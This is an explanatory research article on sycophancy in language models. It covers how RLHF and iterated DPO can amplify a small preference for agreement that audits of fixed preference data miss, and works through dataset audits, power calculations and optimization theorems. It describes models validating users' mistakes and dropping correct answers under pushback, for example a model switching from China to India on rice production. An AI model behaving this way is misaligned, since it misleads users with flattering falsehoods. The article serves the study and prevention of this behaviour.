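# Sycophancy under on-policy preference optimization, and why audits of fixed preference data can miss it

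## How preference training works and what the claim says

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with users, or to validate what they have done, when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. Researchers most often attribute it to preference training, the stage in which a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. One version of this explanation implies that a model can become sycophantic even when an inspection of its preference data finds nothing wrong.

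In concrete form the claim runs like this. A team holds a fixed set of comparisons, each recording which of two answers a rater preferred. Before training, the team pulls out the mixed pairs, meaning comparisons between one answer that agrees with a user's mistaken view and one that corrects it. Suppose there are 400 of them and raters chose the agreeing answer in 208, or 52 percent. The standard error on 400 pairs is 2.5 percentage points, so raters with no preference at all could easily have produced that figure, and the team reports no clear preference for agreement. It then trains the model on answers that the model itself writes and a scoring system grades. At the end the model goes along with users' mistakes far more often than it did at the start. (These figures are invented, but they will be useful below.)

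### What counts as sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a stance that the user states or hints at, even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgment. The user may state the stance directly ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or imply it in a question, such as why so-called experts lie about the climate. The definition excludes errors caused by ignorance, because a model that would give anyone the same wrong answer is not deferring to the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts a case only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly.

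Studies measure three main forms of sycophancy, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark for each in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In the opinion benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. For example, a user who has just explained a lifelong opposition to taxes might ask whether the government should raise them, and the model says no. The model might have said no anyway, so the test is whether its answer changes with the user. Answers to factual questions also change with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 percent.

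Another form of sycophancy is dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which country produced the most rice in 2020. The model correctly answers China. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologizes and names India.

The remaining form, validating conduct, cannot be checked against a fact. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins. The forum judged the poster to be at fault, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. On average, the eight models tested cleared the poster in 42 percent of the cases where the forum had found fault. The paper also cites a deployed case, OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o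 update in April 2025 after public complaints. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

A result about one form of sycophancy does not carry over to another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that a pushback benchmark ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while the benchmark of Cheng, Yu and colleagues ranked it as the least. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors count as sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reserves "opinion sycophancy" for a model that starts out neutral and then endorses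 the user's opinion under pushback, whereas other researchers use the same phrase for echoing a false factual claim. A claim that training made a model sycophantic is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

### From comparisons to a reward

A developer usually begins with a model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example answers to instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x.

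Reward models normally rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the reward of answer A to prompt x. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.2 raises the chance for the higher-reward answer to about 55 percent, and a gap of 1 raises it to about 73 percent. The 52 percent in the opening example corresponds to a gap of 0.08. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

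This formula depends only on differences in reward. If the reward model added five points to every answer to some prompt, it would predict the same choices, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A single score therefore can't show whether the reward model favors agreement. The lean toward agreement, written Δ, is the average extra reward that agreeing answers earn over correcting answers to the same prompt.

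The policy does not simply chase reward. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before preference training:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over answers y that the policy π writes itself. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref. The penalty is there partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse, and in their formulas a larger value means stronger optimization.)

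This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Since the exponent is the reward divided by β, even a small Δ can shift behavior a lot when β is small.

In practice, developers move the policy toward this solution by repeatedly sampling answers and updating on them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, samples answers from the policy, scores them, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces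 the reward model with a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes a shortcut. One can rearrange the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it is

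loss = −log σ( β log[π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] )

Each update shifts probability toward the preferred answer, w, and away from the rejected answer, l, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss doesn't depend on where the two answers came from, so DPO can be run on an old dataset or on answers the policy has just written.

### One round of offline DPO and one of iterated DPO

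Offline training uses a fixed set of compared answers. On-policy training, also called online training, uses answers that the current policy has just generated. Iterated DPO applies the DPO loss in rounds, each using new pairs from the latest policy.

| | Offline DPO | Iterated DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | Usually other models, before training begins | The latest version of the policy |
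| Who scores them | People or an AI judge, once | Usually a reward model or an AI judge, again in every round |
| What the loss sees | The same pairs on every pass | This round's new pairs, sometimes together with older ones |
| What the team reuses | The answers and their labels | The prompts and, usually, the reward model |
| What follows the update | Another pass over the same pairs, or the end of training | The updated policy writes answers for the next round |

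A prompt might come from a user who wrongly believes that India grew the most rice in 2020. In the offline round, the dataset already holds two answers to this prompt and a label marking which is preferred. If both answers correct the user, the pair does not directly compare agreeing with correcting, however often the policy itself would have agreed. In the iterated round, the policy writes its own answers. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic cycle: draw a batch of prompts, collect two answers to each from the current policies, obtain a preference for each pair, add the results to the dataset, and update. Other recipes sample more answers and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. If an answer that agrees with the user gets the top score, the loss makes that kind of answer more likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

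The division is less clean than it looks in the table. In the original outline of DPO, the reference model generates the answers and people label them, so the fixed data can at first resemble the policy's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets, which typically contain other models' answers.

The scoring column matters more for what follows. Fresh human labels in every round are too expensive for most groups, so Dong and colleagues instead train a preference model on existing public comparisons and use it to label the new pairs. Any bias in those comparisons can therefore reach the policy, even though the answers are new. The preference model must also grade answers unlike the ones it learned from. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that reward models in general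 have this problem, and that training the policy on its own answers does not remove it, because the reward model still learned from answers the policy did not write.

### From fixed to fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place offline and online training on a single scale, the number of training updates, s, between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO never refreshes that model, so s is infinite. Iterated DPO has the next-largest s, since it typically works through a whole set of pairs before writing new ones. PPO has a small s, often taking several updates on one batch of answers. GRPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it, has s = 1, and so does online DPO. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO samples two answers from the current policy at each step, has another language model choose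 between them, and updates on that choice.

Developers have a good reason to move from offline toward online training. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions but does not measure sycophancy, Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO model won 53 percent of comparisons and their online DPO model won 83 percent.

How recently the judge was updated needs its own scale, separate from whether the answers are on-policy. *D2PO* (2024) observes that methods of this kind are usually online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the more expensive alternative, in which people label the updated policy's answers and developers retrain the reward model before each new round. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classes both RLHF and iterated DPO as on-policy. This is correct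 for the answers, but it doesn't specify whether anyone has made new preference judgments about them.

### The claim in three parts

The opening story bundles together several assertions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

1. **A small lean toward agreement exists.** To test this, one scores agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompts and averages the difference. Raters and the reward model that imitates them may have different leans, so it is worth measuring both.

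2. **On-policy training enlarges it.** This needs the same sycophancy test before and after the preference stage, and preferably a comparison run whose reward has no lean. A high score at the end is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was already there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

3. **A static audit misses it.** A static audit is a check of the fixed comparisons, before training, for features that predict unwanted behavior. It gives a false negative if it reports no problem and training then produces one. The fair test is to record the audit's verdict in advance, since an analyst who already knows the outcome also knows where to look.

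The first and third parts are in slight tension, because the lean has to be real and the audit has to miss it. This can happen if the lean is too small to detect with the available pairs or if it concerns answers that the dataset does not contain. In the opening example, the small sample alone would be enough to hide the lean. The team would need roughly 2,400 mixed pairs, six times what it has, before a 95 percent confidence interval around 52 percent excluded an even split.

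A stronger reading of the claim is that the sycophancy appears *only* because training was on-policy, and that offline training on the same comparisons would not have produced it. This could be false even if all three parts of the claim are true. Testing it requires a second, offline run that starts from the same model, uses the same comparisons, and moves the policy about as far from the reference model. If the distances differ, an online run that merely optimized harder could be mistaken for confirmation. The mathematics above does not support the stronger reading in the ideal case, because offline DPO and reward-model training fit the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same choices, and Dong and colleagues note that without optimization error they arrive at the same policy. Any difference between them must come from departures from that ideal, such as limited data and answers that the fixed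 comparisons never covered.

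## What audits of fixed preference data find

Auditing preference data for sycophancy requires deciding, for thousands of pairs, which answer agrees more with the user. In the main published audits, researchers had a language model label the pairs and compared its labels with the raters' choices. They mostly found that raters slightly prefer answers that agree with or validate the user. It is harder to tell how much of that preference is sycophancy, because users are often right.

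Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or a better match for the user's beliefs. Each feature took the value +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression is Bayesian because they started by assuming that each weight was close to zero, then updated that assumption using the data.

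On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3 percent of the time. A preference model with 52 billion parameters reached about 72 percent on the same kind of data, so the 23 features capture most of the information a far larger model could use. All else equal, any single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points (a 56 percent chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

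The regression estimates the effect of matching a user's beliefs with everything else equal, including truthfulness. But an answer that endorses a user's mistake is usually less truthful than one that corrects it. When the two answers are compared, the effects of belief matching and truthfulness could nearly cancel, or their sum could even favor the correction. The belief feature also covers users whose beliefs are true.

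Detecting validation of a user's conduct requires different labels. In the first version of their work on social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues selected 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference datasets (946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback). Preferred answers had significantly more emotional validation and indirect language (hedged suggestions instead of plain guidance) than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

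The final version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,445 such requests and shows only small differences between preferred and rejected answers. Emotional validation appeared in 38 percent of preferred answers and 33 percent of rejected ones, indirectness in 58 and 54 percent, and acceptance of the user's framing in 18 and 19 percent. In a further 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, indirectness differed by 6 percentage points, validation by 1 point and framing not at all. Accepting the framing, when its premise is doubtful, is the measured behavior closest to failing to correct someone, and raters showed no preference for or against it. Reassuring a person who asks how to make friends may be good advice, and the labels don't record whether the reassurance was deserved.

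### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built their audit around this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their grader, a language model with detailed instructions, first judges how well supported each of the user's claims is. The labels range from valid through contested and unsupported to invalid. Separate labels cover matters of faith or value and personal experiences that no outsider can check. The grader then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction. On 299 examples that three of the researchers had labeled by hand, the grader matched the majority verdict 92 percent of the time.

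They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public write prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset, kept the roughly 42,000 in which the user made some claim, and split the four-way choices into pairs. Their main measure, the agreeability gap, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more agreeable minus the share in which it is less agreeable.

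| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreeability gap | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately | 15.2% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
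| Share of those pairs that the agreeing answer won | 58% | 55% | 50% |

The gap includes warranted agreement. The last two rows, calculated from the paper's counts of inappropriate agreement, exclude it and are the closest available measure of mixed pairs. HH-RLHF had about 2,700 such pairs and Chatbot Arena about 2,500, so 58 and 55 percent are roughly eight and five standard errors above an even split. If all mixed pairs had the same reward gap, that gap would be about 0.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.2 in Chatbot Arena. These leans are small but real. Community Alignment had no detectable lean.

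Raters reacted more strongly to the opposite error, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one of two answers made this error, it lost about 74 percent of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60 percent of the time in the other two datasets. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

The labels are noisy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models regrade the pairs, and the gap stayed positive in every dataset with every grader. But the graders agreed only modestly on which answer in a given pair was more agreeable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41. Random labeling errors pull the measured rate toward 50 percent. If a grader swapped the agreeing and correcting answers in a fifth of mixed pairs, a true rate of 58 percent would be measured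 as 55 percent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had thousands of mixed pairs, enough to detect leans of this size. A team that checks its own dataset might miss them if the dataset has too few mixed pairs or lacks the answers that matter, or if the team averages over slices in which raters behave differently.

### Too few mixed pairs

Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons, 2 percent of them mixed, and its raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 percent of the mixed pairs. (The 2 percent is invented and a little pessimistic, since mixed pairs were at least 5 percent of everything sampled in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.) The raters then choose the agreeing answer in about 110 of 200 mixed pairs. Raters with no preference would choose it in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The result is 10 / 7.1 = 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Raters with no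 preference would land at least that far from an even split, in either direction, about one time in six.

The team would be correct to report no clear preference, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 62 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap anywhere from −0.08 to +0.49. The upper end is more than twice the true gap of 0.2. The count of 110 is what the team should expect with a true rate of 55 percent. Significance at the usual 5 percent level requires a count of at least about 114, which would occur only about three times in ten at that rate.

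If the observed rate stayed at exactly 55 percent, 385 mixed pairs would be just enough for the interval to exclude an even split. Since the observed rate varies from sample to sample, it is safer to ask how many pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate p:

n ≈ [(0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.55, this gives about 780 mixed pairs, or 39,000 comparisons if 2 percent of them are mixed. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lean away from 50 percent. The team would need about 300 mixed pairs at 58 percent, the rate in HH-RLHF, and about 4,900 at 52 percent, or 245,000 comparisons.

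Ruling out a lean large enough to matter also takes a large sample. Even if 2,400 mixed pairs split evenly, the 95 percent interval would still include a reward gap of 0.08.

### Averages over unlike slices

Averaging over the whole dataset can hide the signal even when a team has plenty of data. In the example above, agreement wins 110 mixed pairs and loses 90. If the team counts the other 9,800 pairs as ties and reports one figure for the whole dataset, the agreeability gap is 20 out of 10,000, or +0.2 percent.

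Real datasets also mix slices in which raters want different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues broke the agreeability gap down by the validity and subject of the user's claim. Some of their slices:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
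| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7% |

The gaps in the first two rows are mostly harmless, since a good answer to a valid claim agrees with it. The fourth row, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is more worrying. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by a wide margin, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF has the largest average gap of the three datasets but only a small gap on these claims, so a team that picked a dataset for its lower average might choose Chatbot Arena and get a larger gap on them. A large gap on these claims can have little effect on the average if they are a small share of the data.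 If they made up 3 percent of a dataset, for example, a gap of +23.4 percent on them would raise the average by 0.7 points.

Opposite gaps in different parts of a dataset can also cancel out in the average. Among the American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap was +10.1 percent on invalid factual claims and −14.2 percent on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. The average for the whole dataset was +1.5 percent.

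The gap also varied with the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on valid claims was +21.8 percent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 percent when the user invited it. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5 percent, so voters there leaned toward the less agreeable answer. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percent in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 percent in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how raters are recruited and instructed explains some of these differences. A person voting on answers to their own question may just pick the one they like.

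Slicing brings back the problem of small samples. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. At that size, the +23.4 percent gap would still be clearly different from zero, but the −2.3 percent gap would not. Anyone who inspects dozens of slices will also find a few that look alarming by chance, so it is better to choose the important ones in advance.

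### Answers the dataset never contained

An audit can't measure a preference if the two answers in each pair never differ in the relevant way, no matter how many pairs it includes or how finely it slices them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. In its example, if both answers to every prompt are secular, or both are traditional, the raters' choices don't show which they prefer. The same is true of sycophancy when both answers give in to the user or both correct them.

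Preference pairs often contain no answer that corrects the user. In a subset of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main grader marked 42 percent of answers as inappropriately agreeing. Only about 17 percent of pairs in these datasets had one such answer and one that did not inappropriately agree, so in roughly a third of pairs both answers must have failed to correct the user, leaving the rater no correction to choose.

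What a dataset can measure depends on how its developers generated the answers. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the difference between two answers into a few recognizable features. They applied it to seven datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. In PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models, the two answers to a prompt differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's developers instead asked one model for four answers that reflect diverse values, and those answers differ more in content.

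The method also showed that Community Alignment annotators favored answers that put things optimistically and left out criticism, which raised the win rate by 12 points after adjusting for length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for agreeable answers in the same dataset, so a team that tested only for agreement would have passed it. The two results are compatible because an answer can leave out criticism without endorsing any particular claim. But a user who asks for an opinion on a weak business plan may be misled whether the answer endorses the plan or only leaves out its flaws.

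Answers missing from the dataset matter especially for on-policy training. If the agreeing answers in a dataset are all short and blunt, and raters dislike them, an audit would find a preference for correction. But the policy might write a long, courteous answer that accepts the user's mistaken point and then adds useful detail. The reward model would have to score this answer even though no rater compared anything like it with a correction. Even in offline training, looking for obvious agreement may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links sycophantic agreement to the choice of model that generated the preference data.

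### When a clean audit is right

A simpler explanation for a clean audit is that the lean is weak or absent. Agreement won half of the roughly 4,300 mixed pairs from Community Alignment. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval would extend only 1.5 points either way. Each annotator's choice produces three pairs, so the interval is somewhat wider, but it still rules out an average lean as large as the one in HH-RLHF. A team with that result has good evidence that its raters do not generally reward unwarranted agreement, although it should still check individual slices of the data.

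Yang and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that preference data are unusually sycophantic. In each of three open models, they found a direction in the activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers to opinion questions. They confirmed that shifting the activations along this direction changed how sycophantic the model was, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families. But preference data did not consistently score higher than the example answers from the earlier fine-tuning stage, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of those examples as preference examples.

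That comparison is more relevant to where sycophancy comes from overall than to what the preference stage adds. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them, so their average level of sycophancy matters. In preference training, the model learns from the difference between two answers, which can be consistent even in a dataset with a low average. The preferred answers score higher for sycophancy, which suggests that the preference data favors it, though Yang and colleagues caution that such scores do not establish cause.

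Raters who prefer agreement are also often right to do so. The wide gaps on valid claims support this, as does the poor performance of answers that challenged those claims. If most users in a dataset are right, a preference for agreeable answers is mostly a preference for correct ones, and an auditor who treats the whole gap as sycophancy will overstate it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward validation, but their choices can still teach a model a broader association between agreement and reward. A reward model that has mostly seen agreement win could then favor it when the user is wrong. An audit of the raters' choices on mixed pairs would find no bias toward agreement, because the raters made no mistake. The study leaves open whether this happens, because it did not train a model on the comparisons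 it audited (its training runs used AI judges with written rubrics).

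## Why a small lean toward agreement grows with optimization

If raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 percent of mixed pairs, an ordinary audit can easily miss the lean. The lean's effect depends on how strongly training acts on it. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship for an idealized training run where the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and the policy reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. They analyze a single round of optimization, but the result extends easily to several.

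### A single round

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β), so call exp(r/β) an answer's weight. For a prompt in which the user is mistaken, let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, so that the average of g is the share of agreeing answers. After training, this share equals the average of g times the weight, divided by the average weight Z. Subtracting the original share leaves a covariance, and this is Theorem 1:

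change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z are both computed over the reference model's own answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers have higher average weights than its correcting ones. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behavior, not only agreement. For example, it applies to whether an answer contains a bulleted list.

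With only two groups of answers, the result becomes simpler. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let M_agree and M_correct be the average weights in the two groups. Then

change = p(1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

or, in terms of odds,

new odds of agreement = old odds × M_agree / M_correct

Suppose the model agrees with a user's mistake 5 percent of the time, and β is 0.2. Suppose also that every agreeing answer has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting answer, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement in 55 percent of comparisons. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 / 0.2), or 2.72, raising them from 0.053 to 0.143. The model now agrees with the mistake 12.5 percent of the time, two and a half times the original rate.

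When optimization is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and agreement changes by approximately p(1 − p)Δ/β. Only the average rewards of the two groups matter, so agreement increases if Δ is positive and decreases if it is negative. Shapira and colleagues call Δ the mean reward gap. At β = 2, the approximation gives a rise of 0.48 percentage points, close to the exact value of 0.50. At β = 0.2, it gives 4.75 points, but the exact rise is 7.5.

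Theorem 2 extends the condition to a set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, sufficiently weak optimization increases sycophancy. Each prompt's covariance is p(1 − p)Δ, so the average gives Δ the most weight on prompts where the model is undecided and very little on prompts where it almost always gives the same kind of answer.

Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, has a similar formula. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, meaning the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Theorem 3 states that

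change in the share of agreeing answers = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring answers, so selection favors whatever is common among them. Because the formula uses only the ranking of answers, best-of-N can be a poor guide to the size of a training effect. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the 16 agrees. When 5 percent of answers agree to begin with, this happens 56 percent of the time, whether the reward gap is 0.2 or 0.002. If rewards instead vary within each group with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.2 barely changes the ranking, and best-of-16 raises agreement only to about 7 percent. With a gap of 0.2, training at β = 0.2 would raise agreement to 12.5 percent in both cases, as long as the rewards in the two groups have the same distribution apart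 from the gap.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Optimization enlarges a lean that is already in the reward. To trace it back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, take the probability p_win that a rater prefers the agreeing one, convert it to log-odds, and average over pairs drawn from the reference model:

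B = average of log(p_win / (1 − p_win))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward. If raters' preferences fit that formula exactly, a reward model with unlimited data reproduces each of these differences, and their average is the mean reward gap. By Theorem 4, Δ is therefore positive exactly when B is, and the proof shows that the two are equal.

B is defined separately for each prompt, so it measures a preference for whatever the user believes rather than for one side of a debate. It can be positive both for a user who thinks a tax cut will pay for itself and for one who thinks no tax cut ever could, so balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove this preference.

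B also differs from the win rate that auditors usually calculate. The win rate averages probabilities, whereas B averages log-odds, which gives lopsided pairs much more weight. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, which is too little to usefully estimate that pair's log-odds. To calculate B, a team has to collect repeated ratings or estimate the log-odds with a fitted model.

Real preferences rarely fit Bradley-Terry exactly, particularly when a dataset pools raters with different tastes. Theorem 5 covers this case. Let ε be the reward model's average error, in probability, on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

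Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

When the lean is small, the theorem guarantees a positive gap Δ only if the average error is also small. If B is 0.2 and the probabilities range from 20 to 80 percent, the average error must be below 3.2 percentage points. With larger errors, Δ may still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the sign does flip. Answers a and b agree with the user, and answers c and d correct the user. Raters choose b over d 98 percent of the time and d over c 94 percent of the time, yet they choose c over b 64 percent of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices. The single lopsided comparison between b and d makes B positive (0.32), but the best-fitting rewards favor correction by 0.07.

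Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. The wide gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, is consistent with the conjecture, although that dataset differs from the others in many ways.

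### When the majority preference points the wrong way

A majority preference for agreement among raters is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to increase agreement. The cases below all start with 5 percent agreement. Two adapt constructions from Shapira and colleagues' appendix, with new numbers, and the last reverses one of those.

| Rewards | Raters choose agreement | Δ | Agreement at β = 20 | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 |
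|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform lean: agreeing answers score 0.2, corrections 0 | 55% | +0.20 | 5.05% | 12.5% | 28% |
| Rare terrible agreement: as above, but 5% of agreeing answers score −5 | 52% | −0.06 | 4.99% | 12% | 27% |
| Rare excellent corrections: uniform lean, but 1% of corrections score 1 | 55% | +0.19 | 5.05% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Rare excellent agreement: corrections score 0.2, agreeing answers 0, but 1% of agreeing answers score 1 | 45% | −0.19 | 4.96% | 4.6% | 61% |

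When agreement is occasionally terrible, raters mildly prefer most agreeing answers but almost always reject a few, perhaps because those few endorse something dangerous. These strong rejections pull the average reward for agreement below the average for correction, even though agreement wins most comparisons. Very weak optimization therefore reduces agreement slightly, but this effect disappears quickly as optimization strengthens. Once β falls below about 9, training has suppressed the terrible answers so thoroughly that they no longer offset the mild preference for the other agreeing answers, and agreement grows almost as much as it would have without them.

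Under stronger optimization, the highest rewards matter more than the average. If one correction in a hundred earns a very high reward, training makes responses like it more common until the model almost never agrees, even though raters chose agreement in 55 percent of pairs that contained one agreeing response and one correction.

The reverse case is more troubling for an auditor. Raters choose the correction in 55 percent of mixed pairs, so even an audit with unlimited data would show that they prefer corrections. The high-scoring agreeing answers make up only 1 in 2,000 of the reference model's answers, and raters would pick one over a typical correction only 69 percent of the time. At β = 0.2, the overall rate of agreement falls slightly, but the share of these high-scoring answers grows from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 36. At β = 0.1, they make up most of the model's answers.

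### Several rounds

The extension to several rounds is not in Shapira and colleagues' paper. It assumes that the reward stays fixed, that each round reaches its optimum, and that all agreeing answers have the same reward, as do all correcting answers. The last assumption can be relaxed if rewards in the two groups have the same distribution apart from the gap, because the variation then cancels out of the ratio of weights.

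Suppose that each round uses the last checkpoint as its reference model. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β). The second starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, and leaving out the rescaling constant, the policy is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

so the odds of agreement are

odds after k rounds = starting odds × exp(kΔ/β)

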